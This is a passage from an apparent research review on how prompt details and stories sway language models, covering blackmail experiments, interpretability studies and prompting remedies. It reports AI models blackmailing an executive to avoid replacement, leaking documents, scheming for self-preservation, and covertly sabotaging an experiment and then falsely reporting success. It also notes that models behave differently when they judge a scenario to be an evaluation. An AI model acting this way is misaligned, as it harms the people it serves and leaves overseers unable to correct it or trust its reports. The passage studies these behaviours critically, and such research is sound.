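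- **Different goals.** In a related test, Claude Opus 4 could leak secret documents to a competitor. The rate ranged from 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was to protect individual autonomy. The plot alone therefore doesn't determine what the model does, although each goal also suggests a different kind of character.
- **A line about goals.** The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions, told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. One user found that the self-preservation seemed to depend on this line. Lynch replied that the behaviour persisted without it. Both could be right if the line matters less when the rest of the scenario is more extreme.
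- **A more realistic office.** Nostalgebraist rewrote the scenario to resemble a real change of software supplier and was surprised that Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself. This weakens the claim that only the strange details caused the behaviour, although the line about goals again seemed to matter.
- **A permissive prompt.** *From 8B to Frontier* reports that more permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of a small model, Ministral 8B, from 18% to 68%.

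These results show that the behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. None of the experiments changes how dramatic the story is while keeping what blackmail could achieve the same.

### Models that thought the situation was real

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before it acted. The model concluded that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs and that it was an evaluation in 64.8%. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

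This seems to contradict the idea that the model was playing along with a test. But Anthropic didn't assign the beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to call a situation real might also have led it to blackmail. Being in a story is also different from being in an evaluation. A character in a thriller believes the events are real, so a model absorbed in the plot might say so too.

Stopping to ask what kind of situation this is apparently prevented most of the blackmail. The implied overall blackmail rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the runs where the model gave no verdict, compared with 86% or more in the earlier tests with a threatened replacement.

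Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for similar behaviour in newer models. In one scenario, an AI research agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project leader has overruled it and restricted its right to post, and the experiment is due to start at 22:00. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing a file with zeros and then reporting success. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in 200.

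In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These results don't support the earlier pattern, but there are too few runs to refute it. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that another model's low rate may only mean that they didn't find the details that would affect it. This story also has a wronged hero and a deadline.

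### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic later investigated why its models had resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Training in other skills might have had a harmful side effect. Or the safety training, which was almost entirely chats, might have included too few tasks in which the model used tools, so that in those tasks it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text.

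They favour the last explanation, that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. One test changed only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, although the rate was still high with its own name. The name doesn't change what sabotage would achieve, so this is good evidence that the role matters.

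They also trained a model on 14 million tokens of invented stories in which an AI behaves well, before giving it ordinary chat training. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the model misbehaved less than one trained without them. In a larger experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% when they combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

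Other training data worked even better. The rates below are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, all for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
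| A larger set of these | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The result from the small set of advice conversations is the most impressive because those conversations don't resemble the tests. The user has the dilemma in these conversations, and the AI only gives advice. The model trained on them also did better in a broader assessment than the models trained on resisting temptation. The quality of the answers was crucial, and without a final step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

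Kutasov and colleagues then trained several versions of a smaller Claude model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The versions first trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage. Claude Opus 4.5, which received this kind of training, scored 0% on the blackmail-style tests. Kutasov and colleagues note that this doesn't rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't test.

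### Was fiction about AI the cause?

Anthropic's public statements went further than its data. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company attributed the behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. In its technical post, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

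The experiments establish a remedy for the blackmail, but they don't show that stories about evil AI caused it. Nobody removed those stories from Claude's training data to see whether the blackmail stopped. The story experiment also didn't compare its stories with an equal amount of other fiction, such as stories about kind people. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* makes the same objection, and the discussion below it offers two other explanations. The model may have copied blackmail stories about humans, with itself in the role of the resentful employee, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. Training on many positive stories could have suppressed the behaviour in either case.

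Kutasov and colleagues think reinforcement learning is an unlikely source because their models' behaviour improved during it. But those runs used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so they can't show the effect of training on coding or other skills, which was one of the explanations the researchers set out to test.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, provide the missing kind of experiment, though with much smaller models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different text. The models then chose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant in 2,671 imagined situations:

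| Training text | Bad action chosen |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate, which supports Anthropic's explanation, but the filter removed most discussion of AI and not only the dark stories. The documents about bad AI raised the rate by six points, to about what guessing would produce. On 1,503 further questions, for which Tice and colleagues had written no matching documents, the documents about bad AI didn't raise the rate at all, and those about good AI lowered it from 40% to 6%.

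After chat training, the model trained on additional documents about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more stories about evil AI produce worse models. Training text about AI can clearly affect the choices a model makes for an AI character, but answering a two-choice question is very different from planning blackmail over several steps.

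### Separating a story from a goal

A model that follows a story and a model that pursues a goal will both blackmail Kyle when blackmail is dramatic and also effective. A test has to separate the two. The following versions are invented:

| Version of the scenario | If the model pursues the goal | If the model follows the story |
|---|---|---|
| The original emails | Blackmail | Blackmail |
| The same emails, but nobody can stop the shutdown any more | Little blackmail | Blackmail still common |
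| A dull scenario with an effective forbidden action | Forbidden action common | Forbidden action rare |

In the dull scenario, the replacement could be one line in a long maintenance list. The agent could delay the replacement by changing a date in a settings file that its instructions tell it not to edit. The tester would also need a version without the replacement to see how often the agent edits the file anyway. In the version where nobody can stop the shutdown, the tester should count threats separately from acts of revenge, since revenge would make sense in a thriller even when blackmail no longer does.

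A model may also play a character who pursues a goal competently. Such a model would stop threatening Kyle once threats became useless, so it would fall under goal pursuit in the table. Changing the role while keeping the consequences the same, as in the test that changed Claude's name, can help distinguish this from a goal the model has outside the role. If the rate of sabotage depends on the name or the genre, the apparent goal comes at least partly from the character.

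## Looking for the cause inside the model

Changing one detail of a prompt can show that an association affects the answer, but not which part of the model is responsible. The name "attention bleed" suggests that the attention step causes the problem by mixing in too much information from the wrong words. Researchers can check this in open-weight models by reading and changing the model's internal numbers.

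Finding a pattern inside the model that accompanies errors shows only a correlation, because the pattern may be a side effect of whatever causes them. If researchers change one part of the network and the answer changes too, that part affects the answer, at least in that model and on that task.

### What an attention weight shows

An attention head computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each token up to and including $i$, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the values $v_j$ in those proportions:

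$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of each key, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. Each weight is the proportion of a token's value in the mix, but the token's effect on the answer also depends on the value itself.

Suppose a model is choosing between walking and driving to the car wash, and one attention head gives a weight of 0.6 to "metres" and 0.1 to "car" (the figures are invented). With a weight of 1, the value of "metres" would raise the lead of "walk" over "drive" by 0.5, and the value of "car" would lower it by 8. Multiplying by the actual weights gives contributions of +0.3 and −0.8, so "car" has the larger effect even though it gets a sixth of the weight.

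Attention weights can mislead in other ways. After the first layers, the numbers stored at "metres" already include information from earlier words, so a head that attends to "metres" may be picking up information about the car. Later layers can cancel what a head adds. Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token's numbers separately and can supply learned associations. A model could therefore attend to the right words and still produce the wrong answer.

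### Told not to say a word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compared attention in failures and successes on a simple task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, had to answer in one word without using the obvious word, for example by completing "The capital of France is" without "Paris". As in attention bleed, the association with the obvious word competes directly with a stated rule.

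Rana first measured how likely the model was to say the word when nothing forbade it. This probability, $P_0$, is the "semantic pressure" of the prompt. The model then answered each of 2,500 prompts 16 times with the rule in place. It broke the rule in 5% of the runs when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. The fitted curve is

$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

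The strength of the association predicts the average rate of failure well, but individual prompts vary widely around the curve.

For the internal analysis, a prompt counted as a failure if the model's most probable answer contained the forbidden word. These are the averages for prompts with a $P_0$ of at least 0.8:

| Measure | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the forbidden word in the rule | 1.1% | 1.2% |
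| Attention to "Do not" | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Attention to the question | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| Fall in the word's probability due to the rule | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Feed-forward push towards the word, last layer (logits) | +12.4 | +9.7 |
| Attention push, last layer (logits) | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Across all prompts, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern does not by itself explain the failures. The first version of the paper did not include the comparison with successes. The figures are averages over all heads, so a few heads could still behave differently when the model fails.

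Successes and failures differ late in the network. Rana used the logit lens, which converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if the model stopped there. Without the rule, the forbidden word became probable at the same point in both groups, in the last six of the 28 layers. With the rule, its probability peaked and then fell in the successes but kept rising in the failures. In those layers, the feed-forward networks pushed towards the word, more strongly in failures, while attention ended up pushing against it.

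The evidence so far is correlational. Rana also intervened with activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another. For 250 prompts, Rana replaced the numbers at the last position of the prompt with those from a run without the rule, one layer at a time. Up to layer 17, this changed almost nothing. In the successes, replacing the numbers after the final layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, but some increase had to occur there because the model computes its output at that position directly from those numbers.

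The results from two or three layers before the end are more informative. Copying the numbers from those layers raised the word's probability in the successes by only 0.02 to 0.07, so the last layers must have applied most of the rule's effect again. They could only have obtained the rule through attention, since nothing else in a transformer moves information between positions. Attention evidently matters for following the rule, even though its average weights can't be used to predict when the model will fail. It could also have influenced the feed-forward push, because the feed-forward networks process attention's output.

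In failures, the same patch lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that naming the word had sometimes made it more likely. Comparing outputs with and without the rule supports this, since the rule raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, the rule clearly lowered the probability, but not enough to prevent the failure.

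These results come from one model with 7 billion parameters. Part of the contrast in the table follows from how Rana defined failure, because a forbidden word can be the most probable answer only if its probability stays high despite the rule.

### Testing interference from a word's usual meaning

In the classic Stroop task, people name the ink colour of words that spell a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. They are slower than when the word and ink match, because reading the word is automatic.

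Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used redefined words to build a version for language models. A prompt might state that "doctor" means "forest" and ask for a word related to "doctor". The answer should be "forest", but "hospital" fits the usual meaning. A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with few associations, such as "class", and keeps the same two possible answers.

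The score is the lead of the defined answer over the familiar one:

$$S = \log P(\text{forest}) - \log P(\text{hospital})$$

Interference is the score with the neutral word minus the score with "doctor". For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct the two scores were about 16.6 and 8.0, so the interference was 8.6. "Forest" was around 17 million times as probable as "hospital" with the neutral word and still about 3,000 times as probable with "doctor", so a tester who looked only at the model's answer would have seen nothing wrong.

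Wang tested 176 redefinitions in four prompt formats on 11 open-weight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. Average interference ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 across the models, which lowers the odds of the defined answer by a factor of about 4 to 15. It was largest for arbitrary redefinitions like "doctor" (3.97) and smallest when a word took on its opposite meaning (1.16). The more strongly a model preferred the familiar answer without any redefinition, the more interference it showed, except when the word took on its opposite meaning.

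Because these comparisons change the prompt in controlled ways, they show that the usual meaning affects the probabilities, but not how often it changes a freely written answer.

Wang then patched five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, using only the opposites. Copying activations from the control prompt at the defined word, its new meaning and the later question restored 92% to 106% of the lost lead. This recovery is not surprising, because the prompts differ at two of those positions, and patching them early is close to swapping the word itself. When the activations for the new meaning came from a different item, the recovery fell in all 142 cases. But that item usually had a different meaning, so the drop could come from losing the link between word and meaning or from inserting a wrong meaning.

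The familiar answer became less likely under both the patches that worked and those that failed. The two groups differed in how much support the defined answer kept. A model may therefore go wrong because the task content loses its influence, and not only because the association is strong.

*AI fails classic attention test*, a PNAS Nexus news release, describes a 2026 paper in which Suketu Patel and colleagues gave models the original colour task as images. When words and ink colours didn't match, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of 5 words, 57% in lists of 10 and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results.

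Accuracy could fall on longer lists because of interference, but also because a model loses its place. Lists of 40 coloured blocks would show how much of the fall is due to losing its place. The mixed lists, in which some words matched their colour and others didn't, are stronger evidence of interference. Accuracy on the mismatched words in these lists dropped to nearly 0%. Guessing among a handful of colours would sometimes have been right, so the models were probably reading the words.

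Patel and colleagues conclude that machine attention has fundamental limits compared with biological attention. But their experiment measures models' answers, not their attention weights. Although the two kinds of attention share a name, a transformer's poor performance on a test of human attention doesn't show that its attention heads are at fault.

The strength of interference varies between models. Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with an adapted version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much harder people find it to sort words when the categories go against a stereotype. They analysed refusals and badly formatted replies separately from sorting errors. When the task paired gender and career against the stereotype, Claude Sonnet 4 sorted words as instructed 8.6 percentage points less often, with an interval from about 3 to 17 points. The effect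 was weaker in Gemini 2.5 Pro and minimal or absent in GPT-5. These differences suggest that training can remove much of the interference, although this too is a test of behaviour.

### Repetition and the attention heads behind it

Contextual entrainment, the tendency to favor any token that has already appeared in the prompt, has the most direct link to attention. *Llama See, Llama Do* found it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, then searched one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, for the attention heads responsible.

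The method puts a switch on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and trains the switches to widen the gap between the correct answer and the distracting word, while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, turning off 36 heads was enough. One prompt contained the statement that the capital of Germany was Moscow, followed by a question about the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the model's second and fourth most probable tokens. With the 36 heads off, they fell to 53rd and 68th.

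The effect came from intervening on the heads, and it held on questions that the switches were not trained on. Accuracy on several other tasks fell by at most 3%, so the heads are not essential for answering in general. But each type of question needed a different set, from 3% to 11% of all heads, so the model has no single "distraction circuit". The correct capital ranked first on average with or without the distracting sentence, so entrainment in this test changed the probabilities far more than the answers.

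*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the work to whole sentences and tested whether the same heads matter across question types. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Liu and Chu switched off the 2% to 4% of heads shared by at least half of the question types. Entrainment, measured as the average rise in log-probability per token of a repeated sentence, fell from 2.02 to 1.11. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01.

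They also measured how often the models answered correctly. An instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.8% of test questions correctly when the questions appeared alone and 77.7% when they followed an unrelated true statement, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. With the shared heads turned off, its accuracy returned to 82.2%, so entrainment explains most of the loss for that model. The base version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 61.5% to 7.8%. Turning off the shared heads also cut its entrainment by about half, but its accuracy recovered only to 9.3%, so something else must have caused most of its errors.

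In two older model families, larger models were less affected by a false statement placed before the question but more affected by a single random word. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this added text raised the logit of a wrong answer. From the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, with 111 million parameters, to the largest, with 13 billion, the rise after a false statement shrank from 9.69 to 2.30, while the rise after a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97. The second family, Pythia, showed the same pattern. These results are correlations with size, and the study did not examine the models' internal parts.

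Liu and Chu found another change with model size that may be more relevant to attention bleed. Larger models were usually less likely to repeat a sentence from the prompt, but the sentence raised the probability of other statements on similar topics more than it did in smaller models. This suggests that topic associations matter more in larger models and simple copying matters less. They ran the Qwen3 models with extended reasoning turned off, so the result applies only to immediate answers.

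### When common facts crowd out rare ones

Entrainment depends on what is in the prompt, whereas knowledge overshadowing depends on how often the model saw something in training. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked the open model OLMo 7B for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men, because "AI scientist" influenced the answer more strongly than "female". The researchers call this an amalgamated hallucination because the answer combines things that are true separately.

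To test whether frequency is the cause, they controlled the training data. Suppose a model sees "Happy New" followed by "Year" a hundred times for every "Happy Groundhog" followed by "Day". Overshadowing occurs if it then completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The measure is the rate of this error divided by the rate at which the model gets the common case right:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{Year} \mid \text{Happy Groundhog})}{p(\text{Year} \mid \text{Happy New})}$$

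When the group fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on invented events and their dates, $R$ was 46% with a 10 to 1 imbalance in the data and 71% with a 100 to 1 imbalance. $R$ also rose with the imbalance in the other four models they fine-tuned.

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the group fitted a formula to models that they had trained from scratch:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

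$P$ is how many times more often the common case appears than the rare one, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Each doubling of $P$ adds the same amount to the error rate. Two formulas of the same form cover model size and relative prompt length, which is the prompt's total length divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare case. The fitted formulas predicted error rates in fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8%, so the prediction for a true rate of 50% would typically fall between 46% and 54%.

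The formula can't hold for every imbalance. In the 2024 experiments with random token sequences, $R$ for Llama 2 7B rose from 78.5% at 10 to 1 to 100% at 100 to 1. Extending that trend to 1,000 to 1 would give about 121%. Model size had a modest effect within the Pythia family, where the average was 77% with 160 million parameters and 82% with 2.8 billion.

The researchers changed the training data themselves, so these experiments are good evidence that frequency causes this kind of error in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They don't show which part of the network is responsible.

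For larger models there are only single examples. When GPT-4o was given a short question about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. It answered 50% when a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead". This fits the prediction about length, but one pair of prompts is weak evidence.

*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) looks for the parts of the model responsible for overshadowing. As overshadowing grew during training, some attention heads that attended strongly to the distinguishing words dropped out of the circuit, the set of connections behind the answer. When overshadowing declined, such heads appeared in it. This is a correlation, but attention did track the error here, unlike the averages in Rana's experiment. Removing less important connections increased attention to the distinguishing words and restored the correct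 answer. This supports a role for attention, although the intervention changed several connections at once.

### Reading framings and stories in the network

Hwang and colleagues used the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to see where in the network the framings in FRAGILE change a decision. At each layer, they measured how far the framing had moved the model away from its original choice. Cases where the decision changed became clearly distinguishable from the others only in the middle to late layers.

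The difference between the groups appears late, which matches Rana's result. The timing is the useful finding, because the groups were sorted by whether the decision changed and so had to differ at the end. But this is a correlation, and the logit lens can miss information that early layers store in a form it doesn't translate well.

The lens also showed words connected with the framings. When the prompt stressed immediate consequences, "immediate" and "instantly" stood out in Mistral. With vivid wording, "tie" appeared in Llama, which Hwang and colleagues interpret as ambivalence. Value-laden wording, the most effective framing, produced only word fragments with no clear meaning. Because the prompt itself stressed immediate consequences, finding "immediate" inside the model shows that it processed the wording but doesn't show that the wording changed its decision. Hwang and colleagues did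 alter these internal states as part of a remedy, but the full method also changes the prompt.

A bomb story raises the question of whether models have internal parts that respond to stories as such. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for such parts in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features that are ideally easier to interpret. They selected the features most active in texts with people, events and a world for the reader to imagine.

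Llama had 1,211 such features, about 0.1% of the total. Liu and colleagues switched them off and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of random features. The model became worse at predicting text, and the decline was larger for more story-like text. The stories it wrote also became less story-like. In each of 90 pairs, annotators compared a story written with these features off to one written with random features off, and they judged the latter more story-like in 78 pairs.

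The intervention also affected some reasoning. Llama's accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short English story fell by 6.4 percentage points more than when random features were turned off, and Gemma's fell by 9.1 points more. Neither model did significantly worse than the random control on a set of science questions. Results were mixed on tests of whether models make things up.

These models therefore use story-related features to process stories, but nobody has shown that the features make a story override a task. Many of the features also seem to respond to punctuation and sentence endings, so switching them off affects more than how the model processes the plot. One could test their role by giving the model a Minesweeper puzzle in plain wording, as a board game story and as a bomb story, with the features on and off. If the features cause the bomb story to change the model's answers,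 switching them off should bring those answers closer to the ones for the board game story, without making the model worse at the plain puzzle.

### Does the network run out of steps?

Another explanation is the fixed number of layers. A model passes each token through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard. Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a one-word answer. Each layer can perform many operations in parallel, but none that need the result of a later layer. On this account, a model that can't finish the calculation within its layers still has to produce a token, so it uses an association instead.

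A limit on steps doesn't mean that a model will fall back on a strong association when it reaches that limit. It could also guess at random, use a partial result or always choose the same option. Some errors don't need this explanation, because a model can break a rule against saying "Paris" or miss that a car has to be at the car wash on tasks that require no long calculation.

Altered puzzles such as the one about chameleons are stronger evidence against depth as a general cause. Models solved more of them in a new setting, even though the number of steps stayed the same. Rana's results are also evidence against it, because some prompts with equally strong associations succeeded and others failed in the same 28 layers.

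Depth may still matter for some tasks. The Rosencrantz Lab required a one-token answer to a Minesweeper puzzle, and working out the chance of a mine can mean comparing many possible layouts. If the model couldn't complete that calculation, even a weak influence from the story could have decided the answer. One could test this by writing puzzles that need one, three or six deductions in a row and giving each a board game story and a bomb story of equal length. If the explanation is right, the difference between the model's answers under the two stories should grow with the number of deductions when it answers at once, and shrink when it is allowed to write out its working.

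The same argument applies to reasoning models. Each token they write goes back in as input, so a 28-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of working can run up to 28,000 layers of computation in sequence. If too few steps were the main cause of attention bleed, extended reasoning should remove most of it.

The evidence supports this only in part. In the 2025 overshadowing study, asking Llama 2 7B to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 8.5% to 19.2% on questions whose text contradicts a well-known fact. Its accuracy rose only from 28.8% to 30.1% on proverbs with a changed ending, and fell slightly on questions about the time of an event. Reasoning also helped GPT-4o follow the swapped rules of the prisoner's dilemma when the wording was neutral.

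Other results contradict the prediction. Extended reasoning didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet with slightly altered school problems, and longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 worse at counting two pieces of fruit among irrelevant numbers. In the FRAGILE experiments, asking for a rationale first made decisions change more often. These tasks are either very short or have no single correct answer, so the models didn't need extra steps.

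Written reasoning can also carry an association forward. Once a model has written that 50 metres is a short walk, that statement becomes part of its context and may make "walk" more likely in the next sentence. The models of late 2026 may be better at catching such mistakes. But the internal studies described here intervened only on open-weight models of at most 13 billion parameters, and none tested a reasoning model while it worked through a problem.

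## Changing the prompt to reduce the effect

Anyone who uses a model can change its prompt, so prompting is usually the first remedy to try. Its benefit is easy to overestimate, because a prompt that improves answers to one kind of question can worsen answers to another.

The following problem is invented: "My sister has just run a marathon. I need new tyres fitted to my car, which is parked at home. The garage is 200 metres away, and there's a 10% chance that I'll have to wait. Should I walk or drive there?" The car has to be at the garage, so the user should drive. The table applies four remedies to this problem, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

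| Remedy | Applied to the tyre problem | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore irrelevant text | Add "Ignore any details that don't affect the answer." | One sentence |
| Have it state the goal first | Add "First state the goal and what has to be true to achieve it." | A longer reply |
| Have it rewrite the problem and answer the rewrite | The first request produces a version without the marathon. The second request contains only that version. | A second request, and the risk of losing a fact |
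| Restate quantities in a standard form | Write "The probability of a wait is 10%, and the probability of no wait is 90%." | A person or program that finds and converts the quantities |

Stating the goal is the only change that addresses the main difficulty here. Ignoring or removing the marathon might reduce the influence of exercise on the answer, but the short distance would still suggest walking. A model could discard the distance as irrelevant only if it had already worked out that the car has to be there. The standard form matters for questions about whether a risk is worth taking, and this is not such a question.

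### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant text usually helps only a little. When Shi and colleagues gave Codex this instruction, it regained about a quarter of the accuracy it had lost when irrelevant sentences were added to the prompt.

In their gain-loss study, Zhang and colleagues told models to identify the chances of success and failure and to ignore whether the prompt described them in positive or negative terms. The share of recommendations that differed between the gain and loss versions fell from 34.2% to 22.8%. Since 7.1% of answers differed even when the prompt stayed the same, the instruction removed about 40% of the framing effect.

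*Lost in the Noise* reports less consistent results. It tested prompting on 11 datasets with three kinds of added material: random documents, unrelated chats, and misleading text written to resemble the question. For Qwen3-4B, prompting's effect on the average score ranged from −6.2% to +2.0%, depending on the material. For a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's output, it ranged from −27.4% to +128%.

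The 128% increase in the average score, from 6.3 to 14.4, is less impressive than it sounds because it comes almost entirely from one tool-use test, where the score rose from 0.8% to 3.5%. The study uses a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. Had the tool-use score stayed at 0.8%, the average would have been 6.4.

### Having the model state the goal first

Jo tested the STAR template, which makes the model write down the situation, task, action and result before it gives advice. The template comes from job interview preparation. For the tyre problem, the task line might be "get the car to the garage", which leads naturally to the advice to drive.

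Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the 100-metre car wash question 20 times with each of these additions:

| Added to the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role and facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 6 of 20 |
| The role and the STAR template | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the template and the facts | 19 of 20 |
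| All of these and more background | 20 of 20 |

Adding only the role made no difference, so lengthening the prompt was not enough by itself. The template helped more than stating where the car was. The last three rows are too close to rank. Even if the prompts were equally good, a gap as large as the one between 17 and 20 would appear in about 23% of repeats.

Jo attributes the correct answers to the task line. In all 17 correct replies with the role and template, that line was mainly about the car, and in the three wrong ones it was about the person. But a model that already favours driving may be more likely to mention the car, so this pattern doesn't prove that the line caused the answer. A tester could check by writing the task line for the model, making the car its subject in half of the runs and the person in the other half.

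A bigger gap in Jo's experiment is that driving was always correct. If the car were already at the car wash, a model that wrote "get the car to the car wash" out of habit would give the wrong advice.

The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the template in a ten-line prompt, the model answered correctly in all 100 runs of the larger test. Jo then put the template inside the prompt of InterviewMate, a job interview coaching product. That prompt is more than 60 lines long. The model answered correctly 0 out of 20 times with one user's profile and 6 out of 20 times with another's. The profiles described work experience and had nothing to do with cars.

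Jo blames instructions that encourage the model to answer before it reasons, such as "Lead with specifics". In a separate manual trial, the model began with the wrong answer, "Short answer: Walk". It then worked through the template, identified that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The long prompt also gave the model the role of a job candidate and asked for most answers in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. Deleting only the answer-first instructions would show how much they matter. Jo also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so part of the 100% may be due to the newer model. The model ran with extended reasoning turned off, and with it on, it might have worked through the problem before starting its reply.

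A general request for step-by-step reasoning is not a reliable substitute for stating the goal. In *DAGGER*, distractors lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of maths problems, even though the prompt included five worked examples of such reasoning.

### Having the model rewrite the problem

The best-known early version of this remedy is System 2 Attention. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had a model first rewrite the prompt without the parts that might mislead it, then sent only the rewrite in a second request. The method is named after the psychological idea of a slow, deliberate "System 2" and does not change the model's attention heads.

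In one example, Megan has 5 pieces of candy. Mary has three times as many and then adds 10 more, so she has 25. The prompt also mentions that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama 2 70B used the 1,000 in its calculation and answered 328. When the model rewrote the problem first, it left out the sentence about Max and got the right answer.

On GSM-IC problems with a distractor on the same topic, the method raised the model's accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. Accuracy rose more on 200 trivia questions in which the user suggested or rejected an answer, from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model achieved when the prompt contained no opinion. However, those questions test sycophancy, and phrases like "I think the answer is" make an opinion easier to find and remove than a distractor that resembles the rest of the problem.

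Weston and Sukhbaatar point out that the first step may delete something important that the second step cannot recover. Keeping the original text next to the rewrite avoids this but brings back the distractor. The method can also remove useful hints. When the user suggested the correct answer, the model did better with the original prompt than with one containing no opinion, and rewriting the prompt removed that advantage.

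These results come from a model released in 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful for testing because a tester can inspect the rewrite separately from the answer. For example, a tester could present the same Minesweeper puzzle as a bomb story and as a board game story. If the model rewrites both as the same plain puzzle, the story can't affect the second step. If the rewrites differ, the tester can see which facts the model lost or changed.

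### Putting quantities in a standard form

Rewriting the two versions of a prompt in a standard form makes them identical before the model answers. Zhang and colleagues replaced each statement of a chance with a sentence giving both probabilities. "A 60% chance of a positive outcome" and "a 40% chance of not having one" both became a statement that the probability of a positive outcome is 60% and the probability of no positive outcome is 40%.

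They compared this remedy with the instruction to disregard framing, using 32 scenarios, four probabilities and three models:

| Prompt | Recommendations that differed | Average difference in risk rating (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Instruction to disregard framing | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Standard form | 6.7% | −0.01 |

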